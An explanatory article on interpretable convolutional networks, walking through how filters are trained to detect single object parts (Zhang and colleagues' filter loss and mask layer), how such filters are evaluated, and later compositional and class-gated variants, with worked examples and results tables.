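# Interpreting convolutional network filters as detectors of object parts

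## What a filter is and why its meaning is hard to state

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sweeping small learned pattern detectors, called filters, across it in layer after layer. Engineers use CNNs to classify photographs, find objects in them and assist with medical diagnosis. The networks' answers are often accurate, but the reasons for them are obscure. A network that returns "bird" with a score has computed that score from the pixels through a very long chain of arithmetic, and none of the steps is labeled with what it represents.

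One line of research tries to describe filters in terms people already use, the parts of an object. For a photograph that the network classifies as a bird, researchers want to state which filters respond to the head, which to the feet, and how much each adds to the score. The best-known attempt is *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018), which Zhang, Yang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. They trained filters to respond to single parts, named the filters by hand and summarised the network's predictions in a decision tree.

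### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a grey-scale photograph as a grid of brightness values. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, which start out random and change during training. To apply the filter at one position, the network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the products. Convolution repeats this step at every position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a curve detector, whose high weights trace a curve, so the sum is large wherever the image contains a similar curve.

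In the toy example below, the image has 5×5 pixels and contains a short vertical stroke. The 3×3 filter has positive weights in its middle column and negative weights in the columns on either side.

$$
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The filter fits onto the image in nine positions. In the top right position the stroke lies under the middle column and the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. One step to the left, the stroke lies under a column of negative weights and the sum is −3. The network then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces every negative number with zero:

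$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&-3&6\\0&-2&4\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{ReLU}\;}\;
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&6\\0&0&4\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The right-hand grid is the filter's feature map for this image, and each number in it is an activation. Researchers say a filter "fires" where its activation is high. This one fires most strongly in the top right corner, so the map shows that a vertical stroke is present and roughly where it is. Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one big weighted sum.

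A real layer holds hundreds of filters and produces one feature map for each. The next layer takes in the whole stack of maps, so its filters detect combinations of the patterns that the previous layer detected. Stacking layers also widens the receptive field, the region of the original image that influences one activation. In the toy case, the 6 depends on nine pixels. If a second layer applied another 3×3 filter to the whole 3×3 map, its activation would depend on all 25.

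In the last layers, a filter's receptive field is often much larger than the thing the filter responds to. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, point out that it can be much larger than a small part such as an ear, which may sit off-centre within it. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, note that the region that influences an activation in practice is also smaller than the filter sizes imply. A peak in a feature map therefore gives a location but only a vague outline.

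After the last convolutional layer, called the top convolutional layer, the older networks in this literature switch to fully connected layers. A unit in a fully connected layer has no position in the image. It takes a weighted sum of every activation in every feature map, applies a ReLU and passes the result to the next layer. The final layer produces one score for each class.

### Why the search for parts starts at the top

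Filters close to the pixels have small receptive fields, so they can detect only small patterns. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels the filters of a trained network by comparing their activations with annotated images. Applied to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early and much-studied CNN, the method found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more detectors for objects and parts in the fifth. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also found that parts emerge more in deeper layers.

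The top convolutional layer is also practical to study because only the fully connected layers separate it from the score, so the route from a part to the prediction is short. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on the feature-extracting portion of vision networks still concentrates on the top layers because they are the most likely to carry meaning.

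### Filters with mixed meanings

A filter's firing can make a part more likely to be present without making it likely. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) gives the standard example of an ordinary high-layer filter that fires on both a cat's head and its leg. No single part name fits such a filter, which in the toy feature map might produce a 6 at the head and a 4 at the legs.

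The cat is only an illustration and doesn't show how common this is. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured that in two ways, using an AlexNet adapted to object detection. In one analysis, they tested whether any filter or combination of filters reliably detected each of 105 annotated parts. The filters reliably detected only 34 of them, even though the researchers fitted a correction that turned each rough receptive field into a tight box and searched automatically for the best combinations. Most of the detected parts were large or distinctive for their object, such as torsos, heads and wheels.

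In the other analysis, people looked at the ten images of an object class that activated a filter most, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the regions always covered the same thing. On average, about 7% of the filters matched a part of that class. About another 10% matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together, but most matched nothing consistent.

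Those numbers are lower than other work suggests. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and the raters accepted a description for 194 of them. The two results are compatible because Bau and colleagues counted any concept, including whole objects and textures, and showed the strongest responses across all images, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues worked class by class. A filter that detects wheels easily passes the broader test, even though its responses to pictures of cats look like noise.

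Selection can also make filters seem easier to interpret than they are. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that recognising a given class depends mostly on about nine filters, and that 40% of those respond to a nameable part. Anyone who inspects only these filters will overestimate how much of the layer responds to nameable parts. Similarly, a filter that seems to detect one thing at its strongest activations may respond to a mixture of things at weaker ones. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this criticism of Network Dissection, which keeps only the top 0.5% of each filter's activations.

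Newer networks have the same problem. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, that fires strongly on both digital clocks and cauliflower. Such a filter is usually called "polysemantic", and "channel" is another name for a filter's feature map. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit in DINOv2, a recent model that learned from unlabelled images, that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

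Hesse and colleagues cite two explanations. The network may store each concept as a combination of many filters, so each filter holds a bit of several concepts. Or it may store more concepts than it has filters by overlapping them, which is called superposition. Superposition does least harm when the concepts rarely occur together, like a beak and a car mirror. That fits clocks and cauliflower well but the cat less well, since most pictures of a whole cat show both head and legs. A simpler guess for the cat is that ordinary training doesn't discourage the mixture, because both parts are evidence for "cat" and a filter that fires on either helps the score.

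An experiment by Bau and colleagues supports the idea that a network can be accurate without each filter matching a clear concept. They used a rotation to replace the 256 top-layer filters of an AlexNet with random blends of the same filters. The next layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the information available for classification stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts that single filters matched fell by 80%. Ordinary training therefore produces filters that match concepts much more clearly than random blends do, but it does not reward making every filter match a single concept.

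A filter that fires consistently on one region can still be hard to name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that the region may cover only a fragment of a named part, or the joint between two parts.

### Heat maps and part explanations

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is with a heat map, which doesn't require naming what the filters detect. A heat map, such as one produced by Grad-CAM, colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the score. This can be enough to catch a gross error. For example, Zhang and Zhu use heat maps to show that a network that had learned to detect lipstick in photographs of faces relied on parts of the face unrelated to lipstick.

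A heat map covers only one image, and a person has to interpret each map. If the area around a bird's head glows, the viewer can't tell whether one filter was responsible or fifty, or how much the head contributed compared with the feet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead want statements such as "a head filter contributes 2.32%, and a feet filter contributes 0.72%". These percentages are small because many filters share the total. In a layer of 512 filters, an equal share would be about 0.2%, so that head filter contributes roughly twelve times an equal share. Researchers can add up such percentages over all the head filters and compare them across thousands of images without inspecting the images themselves.

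A sentence that refers to a "head filter" is false if the filter does not detect heads, whereas a heat map involves no claim about what the filter means.

### The task in four steps

To get from a trained classifier to statements of that form, someone has to do the following.

1. Obtain filters that each respond to one part. Zhang and colleagues do this with an extra training penalty, the filter loss.
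2. Name the filters, deciding that this one is "head" and that one "tail".
3. Compute each filter's contribution to the score for a given image, and add up the contributions of all filters that share a name.
4. Summarise over many images. The network may classify a standing bird mainly by its head and a flying bird by its wings, and the decision tree groups images whose explanations are alike.

A mistake in one step of this list carries into the later steps, even if all the arithmetic is correct. For example, someone might name the filter with a 6 at the cat's head and a 4 at its legs "head" in step 2. If the fully connected layers weight both places equally, step 3 then credits the head with all 10 units, although 4 of them came from the legs, and step 4 repeats the error for every cat in the group.

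One can label the filters of a finished network as they are, as Bau and colleagues did, or train a network whose filters are easier to label. Surveys call the first approach post-hoc and the second self-interpretable. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, argue that post-hoc methods often fail to capture faithfully how a network reaches its predictions. However, training a new network to be easier to interpret doesn't explain a classifier already in use. Zhang, Wu and Zhu also accepted from the start that their constraint might reduce accuracy somewhat.

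The decision-tree method is a hybrid, since it uses specially trained filters and builds the tree afterwards. Hesse and colleagues take a middle course by splitting a mixed filter of a finished network into separate filters, plus a small correction term, without changing the network's output. On average, the new filters' activation was slightly higher than the original on their own concept and slightly negative on the other. Their procedure finds mixtures by comparing classes, so it would split a filter that mixes clocks and cauliflower but miss one that mixes the head and legs of one animal.

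### Which networks this work covers

The founding experiments, from the first interpretable filters to the decision tree, used AlexNet and three networks from the VGG family, a slightly later design that is also a plain stack of layers. The images were photographs of animals in 37 categories. Zhang and colleagues chose animals because their bodies bend, which makes parts hard to locate, and because these datasets came with annotated parts to check results against.

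They left out residual networks such as ResNet. Their skip connections add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, so a single feature map contains the patterns of several filters. In the decision-tree paper, Zhang and colleagues state that the filter loss is incompatible with skip connections.

That exclusion matters more now than it did then. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines a fair sample of the models researchers study today: ResNets, ConvNeXt (a modernised CNN), several kinds of vision transformer, the self-supervised DINO models and the older VGG-16. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a broader shift from networks that learn one task from labelled images to large general-purpose ones that users adapt. *VisionHOPE* (2026) still counts modern CNNs as competitive. But ConvNeXt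 and the vision transformers also have skip connections, so the original method does not apply to them without changes.

Activations are even harder to interpret in transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Bağcı and colleagues treat a token as the counterpart of one position in a CNN's feature map, so they can analyse both kinds of model in the same way. But self-attention lets every token use information from the whole image, so the position of an activation is a much weaker clue to the part that caused it than in a CNN.

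## Training filters to respond to a single part

The training images have category labels, such as "bird" or "not a bird", but no part labels, so Zhang and colleagues cannot assign a filter to heads in advance. Instead, they penalise a filter for firing in several places on the same image. They assume that a shape which repeats across an object is probably a texture or an edge, while a part occurs once. An animal's two eyes can still count as different parts under this assumption, because the surroundings of the left eye are a mirror image of those of the right.

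The method has two components. The filter loss applies this penalty during training, alongside the usual classification loss. The mask layer follows the filters and deletes activations far from each feature map's strongest peak. Experiments without the filter loss show that the mask layer is responsible for much of the trained filters' behavior.

### What the filter loss measures

Take one filter and call its feature map x. In VGG-16 the map of a top-layer filter is a grid of 14×14 positions, or units, so n = 14 and there are n² = 196 places where the part could be. The part could also be missing from the image. Zhang and colleagues add a dummy location, written μ⁻, that stands for "part absent", which makes 197 possible answers to the question of where the part is:

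$$
\Omega=\{\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots,\mu_{n^2}\}\cup\{\mu^-\}
$$

If the filter is a good part detector, anyone who sees its feature map can pick out the right answer. Mutual information measures this. It is the average amount by which seeing the map reduces uncertainty about the location. The filter loss is the mutual information with a minus sign, so training that lowers the loss makes the maps more informative about location:

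$$
\text{Loss}_f=-MI(X;\Omega)=-\sum_{\mu\in\Omega}p(\mu)\sum_{x}p(x|\mu)\log\frac{p(x|\mu)}{p(x)}
$$

Here X is the set of the filter's feature maps for all training images, and p(x) is the average of p(x|μ) over the locations, weighted by p(μ).

The prior p(μ) is the probability of each location before seeing the map. Each real location gets α/n² and the dummy location gets 1 − α. Zhang and colleagues set α = n²/(1 + n²) without justifying it, which gives all 197 possibilities the same probability, about 0.5%. This value is strange for a filter that should not activate on any other category, since the part will be absent from far more than one in 197 images.

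### Templates for one peak, or none

To calculate p(x|μ), Zhang and colleagues compare the map with a template, a grid of the same size that describes what the map should look like if the part is at μ. The template for a real location has its highest value at μ and falls off in every direction:

$$
t_{ij}=\tau\cdot\max\!\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert[i,j]-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\,-1\right)
$$

The double bars denote the L1 distance, the number of horizontal plus vertical steps between two units. The constant τ is 0.5/n², and β, which sets how steeply the template falls, is 4 in the original paper. In the 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues start β near 4 and adjust it during training. The template for the dummy location is −τ everywhere.

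For a 14×14 map and β = 4, the formula inside the brackets becomes 1 − 2d/7, where d is the L1 distance from the peak. The table gives the template's values in multiples of τ, and the number of units at each distance when the peak is near the middle of the map.

| L1 distance from the peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template value (× τ) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |
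| Number of units | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 111 |

The template is positive only up to distance 3 from its peak, a diamond of 1 + 4 + 8 + 12 = 25 units out of 196. If the peak is in a corner of the map, only 10 of those units fall on the map. The template's negative values penalise a filter for also firing somewhere else. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) likens the templates to Gaussian bumps that differ only in where they peak, but a Gaussian is never negative, so it would not impose this penalty.

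The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their matching entries. (The papers write this sum as the trace of a matrix product, which strictly would pair each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal, but the rest of the derivation makes sense only with matching entries.) Consider the filter that fires with a 6 at a cat's head and a 4 at its legs, and suppose these positions are at least seven steps apart and the map is zero elsewhere. In multiples of τ, the map's fit is 6 − 4 = 2 with the head template and 4 − 6 = −2 with the leg template. Without the activation at the legs, the fit with the head template would be 6.

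The fit then becomes a probability:

$$
p(x|\mu)=\frac{1}{Z_\mu}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij}x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big)
$$

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the feature maps in the training set, so the likelihood measures how probable a map is, if the part is at μ, relative to the filter's maps for the other images. This comparison is needed to interpret a map of zeros, which has a fit of exactly 0 with every template, including the dummy. A fit of 0 is the best possible with the dummy template, because every activation lowers the fit, but it is poor with a head template if other maps have a strong peak at the head.

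In a simple case with two images, one map has no activations and the other has a single activation of 950. With τ = 0.5/196, the active map's fit with the template at its peak is about 2.4, and exp(2.4) is about 11. The active map then has probability 11/12, or 0.92, under the peak template, and the inactive map has the same probability under the dummy template. If these two templates were the only ones and were equally likely, the mutual information would be about 0.59 bits out of a possible 1. With an activation of 40 instead of 950, it would be about 0.002 bits. Because τ is so small, a modest peak adds almost no mutual information even when it is perfectly placed, so the loss also pushes activations up. That may explain why, in one of the 2019 experiments with VGG-16, the average peak on a filter's own category was 949 with the loss and 41 without it.

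### One category per filter, one place per image

Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into terms that are easier to interpret. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, in bits, and mutual information is the entropy of the location minus the entropy that remains once the map is known. The remaining uncertainty about where the part is can be divided into uncertainty about whether it is present at all and, if it is, uncertainty about its position:

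$$
\text{Loss}_f=-H(\Omega)+H(\Omega'|X)+\sum_x p(\Omega^+,x)\,H(\Omega^+|X=x)
$$

Ω⁺ is the set of the 196 real locations, and Ω′ contains two options, "present somewhere" and "absent". The entropy H(Ω) depends only on the prior (about 7.6 bits for 197 equally likely answers), so training can't change it. Training can lower the presence term, H(Ω′|X), and the position term, the sum at the end.

Suppose a map leaves a 60% chance that the part is at the cat's head and a 40% chance that it is at the legs. The presence term is zero because the part is certainly there, but the position term is 0.97 bits. A map with a faint peak at the head might instead leave a 50% chance that the part is at the head and a 50% chance that it is absent. The position term is then zero and the presence term is 1 bit.

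Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low loss means the filter responds to a single category and is "triggered by a single specific part across multiple images". The formula doesn't fully support this conclusion because it contains no category labels. A filter that fired once on each cat's head and once on each dog's head would have low entropy in both terms. Zhang and colleagues rule this out partly by assuming that different categories do not share parts, on the grounds that a dog's eye and a cat's eye look different in context. They also rule it out in the training procedure, which uses the labels.

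The position term also applies to one image at a time. It is low if each map has one peak, wherever that peak is. If a filter fires on both heads and legs, the term penalises it for every picture that shows both. But a filter that fires on a cat's face and on the back of a cat's head is not penalised, since no photograph shows the two together. The peaks are linked across images because the filter has the same weights everywhere, so it responds to things the network represents similarly. The loss probably leads each filter to respond to the same part across images, but this has to be checked by measurement.

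### The mask layer

The network has no part labels from which to read the location, so it takes the unit with the strongest activation as the part's position. The mask layer then multiplies the map, entry by entry, by the template centred there, and replaces negative results with zero:

$$
\hat\mu=\arg\max_{[i,j]}x_{ij},\qquad x^{\text{masked}}=\max\{x\circ T_{\hat\mu},\,0\}
$$

Apart from the constant factor τ, the mask leaves the peak activation unchanged, reduces the activations near it, and sets those four or more steps away to zero. At most 25 of the 196 units remain nonzero. In the cat example, the 6 at the head remains and the 4 at the legs becomes 0. The mask enforces a single peak by construction, whether or not the filter loss has had any effect on the filter.

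The diamond covers 25 of the 196 units but spans half the image at its widest. VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, and the diamond is seven units across. Zhang and colleagues crop their training images around the animal. Two features that are close together, such as an eye and the nose, can both pass through the mask.

The mask operates during training and in the finished network. The fully connected layers never receive the activations it deletes, so an explanation can ignore those activations without omitting anything that could have affected the score. The mask always uses the template of a real location, even when the part is absent, because the category of a new image is unknown.

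### How the network trains

Zhang and colleagues start from a network trained to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They make all filters in its top convolutional layer interpretable and add another convolutional layer above it with 512 interpretable filters for the VGG networks and 256 for AlexNet. They initialise the new layer and the fully connected layers from scratch, then train the whole network on the animal images.

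For each filter, training repeats the following steps.

1. Find the category whose images activate the filter most in total. This becomes the filter's target category.
2. For an image of the target category, choose the template centred on the map's strongest unit. For any other image, choose the dummy template.
3. Adjust the map according to how well it fits the chosen template, and pass the correction down to the layers below together with the correction from the classification loss.

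The full gradient of the filter loss adds up contributions from all 197 templates. Zhang and colleagues keep only the contribution of the chosen template, on the grounds that after the early stages of training it outweighs the rest:

$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}}\approx-\,p(\hat\mu)\,t_{ij}\,p(x|\hat\mu)\,\log\frac{p(x|\hat\mu)}{p(x)}
$$

(The appendix of the 2019 paper derives the minus sign, but the main text omits it.) When the map fits its template better than it fits the templates on average, the logarithm is positive. Gradient descent then raises activations where the template is positive, close to the peak, and lowers them where it is negative. For images outside the target category, every entry of the template is negative, so the correction lowers the whole map, which ties the filter to one category.

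The weight of the filter loss is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of passes through the training data, so the loss pushes filters towards single peaks most strongly early in training.

### Two measures of a part detector

Zhang and colleagues evaluate the filters with two measures, both of which need images with annotated parts. One of them, part interpretability, adapts the procedure of Network Dissection. For each filter, they take the strongest 0.5% of activations over all positions and images, mark the image regions that produced them, and compare these regions with the outline of each annotated part. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and the filter counts as matching the part in that image if the overlap exceeds 0.2. This threshold is loose, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share a third of their area, but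 it is stricter than the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues used.

For each object part, a filter matches the part in some share of the images that show it. The filter's interpretability is the highest of these shares. The parts are coarse. For birds in VOC Part, one of the three datasets, Zhang and colleagues merge the annotations into head, torso, legs and tail, and count the neck and wings as torso.

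Location instability does not use outlines. If a filter always detects the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the animal's head should be similar in every image. For each image I and each landmark p_k, which is the annotated centre of a named part, Zhang and colleagues measure the distance to the filter's peak as a fraction of the image diagonal:

$$
d_I(p_k,\hat\mu)=\frac{\lVert p_k-p(\hat\mu)\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}},\qquad D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\text{var}_I[d_I(p_k,\hat\mu)]}
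$$

D is the standard deviation of that distance over the 100 images that activate the filter most. Location instability is the average of D over all filters and landmarks, and lower values are better. In a 224×224-pixel image, a value of 0.139 corresponds to about 44 pixels.

Location instability uses only the centre of the active region, so it does not require an estimate of how far a receptive field extends. A filter can also score well by detecting half a head, or another region without a name. But the measure relies on the assumption, which Zhang and Zhu also state in their survey, that distances between parts stay roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues concede that this rules out snakes, whose heads and tails move relative to each other. Even a perfect detector would have some instability for any animal that bends. The measure also uses only the 100 images that activate a filter most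 strongly, so it provides little information about weaker activations.

### Results on animal photographs

The table below shows results for VOC Part, which covers six kinds of animal. Each network had to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images, and the figures are averages over the six kinds.

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, interpretable | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, interpretable (%) |
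|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40 | 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74 | 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66 | 95.39 |

The VGG-16 result of 0.770 means that an average filter matched its best part in 77% of the images that showed the part, up from about half. Interpretability improved for every combination of animal and network except VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

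Single filters also became better classifiers. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues tried to tell birds from random images by checking whether one filter's strongest activation exceeded a threshold. Average accuracy across VGG-16's filters rose from 72.1% to 82.4%.

The interpretable network had lower overall accuracy in all twelve binary comparisons, over four networks and three datasets, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. A drop of a few points can still be a large relative increase in errors. VGG-16's error rate on VOC Part more than tripled, from 1.34% to 4.61%.

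The interpretable networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones when a single network had to distinguish several kinds of animal. With the usual softmax loss, which makes the categories compete, accuracy on the six VOC Part animals rose from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M, from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S and from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues also report gains when the network answers a separate yes-or-no question for each category, such as from 96.73% to 97.99% for VGG-M on thirty categories. But these yes-or-no accuracies are averages over all the answers, and a network that answered "no" to all thirty questions would be right 96.7% of the time, so the ordinary network had learned almost nothing by this measure.

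The gains with softmax are harder to dismiss, but the interpretable networks also had a convolutional layer that the ordinary ones lacked. Zhang and colleagues measured location instability in ordinary networks with this extra layer but did not report those networks' accuracy. The improvement could therefore have come from the extra layer, the mask or the filter loss.

### What the mask does and what the loss does

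The 2019 paper compares location instability across a more informative set of networks, including ordinary networks with an extra layer and networks with the mask but without the filter loss. For networks with a mask, it also reports purity, the share of a filter's total activation that falls inside the positive part of the mask. Purity uses the map before masking, so it measures how concentrated the filter's own response is. These are the averages for VOC Part.

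| Network | Instability, ordinary | Instability, extra layer | Instability, mask only | Instability, mask and loss | Purity, mask only | Purity, mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 | – | – |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.253 | 0.465 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.406 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.370 | 0.566 |

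The mask alone produces nearly all of the improvement in location instability. Adding the filter loss changes the result by 0.002 at most, and for VGG-16 it increases the instability. The extra layer also accounts for some of the improvement over the original networks. On CUB200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs, an ordinary extra layer lowered VGG-16's instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the full method lowered it to 0.076.

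Location instability depends only on where a map peaks, and masking cannot move the peak because it multiplies the strongest unit by the template's largest value. The mask must therefore help indirectly, most likely through the added top layer, which receives maps that the layer below has already cut down to one small region each.

Results for that lower layer, which receives unmasked input, fit this explanation. On VOC Part, the mask alone reduced VGG-16's instability in that layer only from 0.139 to 0.134, while the mask and the loss together reduced it to 0.126. On the thirty animal categories of the other large dataset, the corresponding figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. So the loss makes locations modestly more stable in a layer where masked input can't produce that effect.

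The loss has a much clearer effect on purity, which rose from 0.370 to 0.566 for VGG-16. If activation were spread evenly over the map, a diamond of 25 units would contain about 13% of it, so the filters were already fairly concentrated without the loss. With the loss, 43% of the activation still lay outside the mask. The loss therefore makes filters approximate the single-peak pattern, and the mask removes the activation outside it.

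The loss also makes filters more selective between categories, though they still respond to categories other than their target. In a VGG-16 trained with the loss to give a yes-or-no answer for each of the six animals, a filter's average peak was about 12 times as high on its target category as on the others (949 against 82). Without the loss, it was about 3 times as high (41 against 13). With softmax, the loss raised the ratio from about 11 to 21. The changes for VGG-S were small.

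The published figures don't show how much of the rise in part interpretability, from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16, is due to the loss. Zhang and colleagues calculate that measure after masking, and they do not report it for networks that have the mask but not the loss. The mask makes an interpretable filter's active region compact, while ordinary networks have no mask to remove stray activations. Applying a mask to an ordinary network's maps, with no further training, would take little computation and would show how much of the difference is due to the mask.

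### Where the method does not fit

Zhang and colleagues assume that each image contains a single object. In a photograph of two birds, a head filter that works properly will produce two peaks, one for each head. The loss penalises the filter for this, and the mask deletes one of the peaks. Images with many similar objects, such as cells in a tissue sample, break the assumption much more severely.

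The templates also restrict the shapes a filter can represent. They suit a head or a torso seen from the side, but not an outstretched wing or a strip of sky. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't suitable for textures, so they apply the loss only to high layers.

Having many categories is another difficulty, because each filter belongs to only one. A VGG layer with 512 filters has about 85 for each of six animals, but fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet task. Zhang and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy in such cases unless the layer has more filters.

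Interpretable networks were also easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image's pixels so that the network gives a wrong answer. For networks trained to recognise birds, the average change needed was about 20% smaller for the interpretable VGG-M than for the ordinary one, 13% smaller for VGG-S and 4% smaller for VGG-16. These differences are well within the variation from image to image. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the interpretable network's reliance on parts alone, whereas an ordinary network can also use textures.

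### Groups of filters for irregular regions

A later method drops the templates. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) object that the earlier filters can represent only "ball-like areas". Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of this paper too. The compositional CNN divides the filters of a layer into K groups and trains the filters in each group to fire in the same region, which can have any shape.

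To measure agreement, Shen and colleagues calculate the correlation ρ between the feature maps of two filters over all training images, and add 1 so that the result is never negative. The loss compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between that group and the whole layer:

$$
\text{Loss}=-\left(\frac{W_1}{T_1}+\frac{W_2}{T_2}+\dots+\frac{W_K}{T_K}\right)
$$

For the first group, W₁ is the sum of each filter's similarities to every filter in the group, including itself. T₁ is the sum of the same filters' similarities to every filter in the layer. The sums for the other groups are defined the same way.

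Suppose four filters are split into two groups of two. If all four produce identical maps, every similarity is 2, each group's fraction is 8/16, and the loss is −1. If the filters match within their group but are uncorrelated with the other group, each fraction is 8/12 and the loss is about −1.33. The loss reaches its minimum of −2 only when the groups are perfectly opposed, so that one fires exactly where the other doesn't.

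Shen and colleagues update the groups during training. While the network's weights stay constant, finding the best grouping is equivalent to spectral clustering, which sorts items into clusters by their pairwise similarities. They therefore alternate between training the network for one pass through the data and regrouping the filters. They used 5 groups for most of the binary tasks and 16 for a large collection of celebrity faces, where the filters picked up finer detail. For networks with several categories, they add another loss that makes different groups respond to different categories.

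This loss has no equivalent of the single-peak rule. If all the filters in a group fired on both the head and the legs of a cat, they would agree perfectly with each other. The loss discourages this only to the extent that another group also fires on one of those parts.

Shen and colleagues introduced two measures to compare the methods. Inconsistency is the entropy of a filter's active area over annotated concepts, so a filter whose active pixels all lie on heads has an inconsistency of zero. Diversity is the share of an image's pixels that fall in the active regions of at least a fifth of the filters. Lowering the activation threshold enlarges these regions, which raises both diversity and inconsistency, so Shen and colleagues plotted one against the other over a range of thresholds. At equal diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and networks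 trained with the 2018 filter loss. They also reached higher diversity than the 2018 method, whose filters covered only small parts of the image.

Ordinary networks scored close to a baseline of feature maps shuffled at random between images. This result is less favorable than that of Bau and colleagues, who found that ordinary filters match concepts far better than random blends of filters do. But the two studies use different measures. Shen and colleagues average over all filters and use only a handful of concepts per animal, including the background. A filter that reliably fired on a bird's beak and chest would therefore count as inconsistent, and one that fired anywhere in the background would count as consistent.

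The next table compares accuracy, in per cent, for an ordinary network, the 2018 method and the compositional method.

| Network and task | Ordinary | 2018 filter loss | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one VOC Part animal | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
| VGG-16, birds | 99.86 | 96.51 | 99.27 |
| VGG-16, six VOC Part animals | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |
| ResNet-18, one VOC Part animal | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
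| ResNet-18, birds | 99.81 | 97.12 | 98.49 |
| DenseNet-121, one VOC Part animal | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 |
| DenseNet-121, birds | 99.92 | 99.22 | 98.83 |

The compositional networks lost less accuracy than the 2018 method in most of the binary tasks, but VGG-16 did worse on the six-way task. The VGG-16 rows need some caution because Shen and colleagues' own version included batch normalisation, a step that stabilises training, while they apparently copied the figures for the 2018 method, which are identical to those in the original paper.

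The ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 rows report new experiments on networks with skip connections, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided. Shen and colleagues showed that such a network can be trained with the 2018 filter loss and remain usable, although ResNet-18 lost 4.5 points on VOC Part, more than any network in the original experiments. Their results are the closest this literature has to a replication of the 2018 method, but no independent group has yet repeated the original measurements of part interpretability.

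### Keeping only the category constraint

Other researchers have tried to tie each filter to one category without requiring it to respond at only one place in an image. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) train a table of gates, with values between 0 and 1, that records which filters belong to which class. During some passes through the data, the gates shut off every filter that doesn't belong to the image's class, so the network has to classify the image using only the remaining filters. A penalty keeps most gates closed. After training, the network runs without the gates.

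Liang and colleagues tested this on residual networks from the start. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy stayed at about 92%, and filter activations became more informative about the class. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. The gates can also let similar classes share a filter, which eases the shortage of filters that occurs in the 2018 method.

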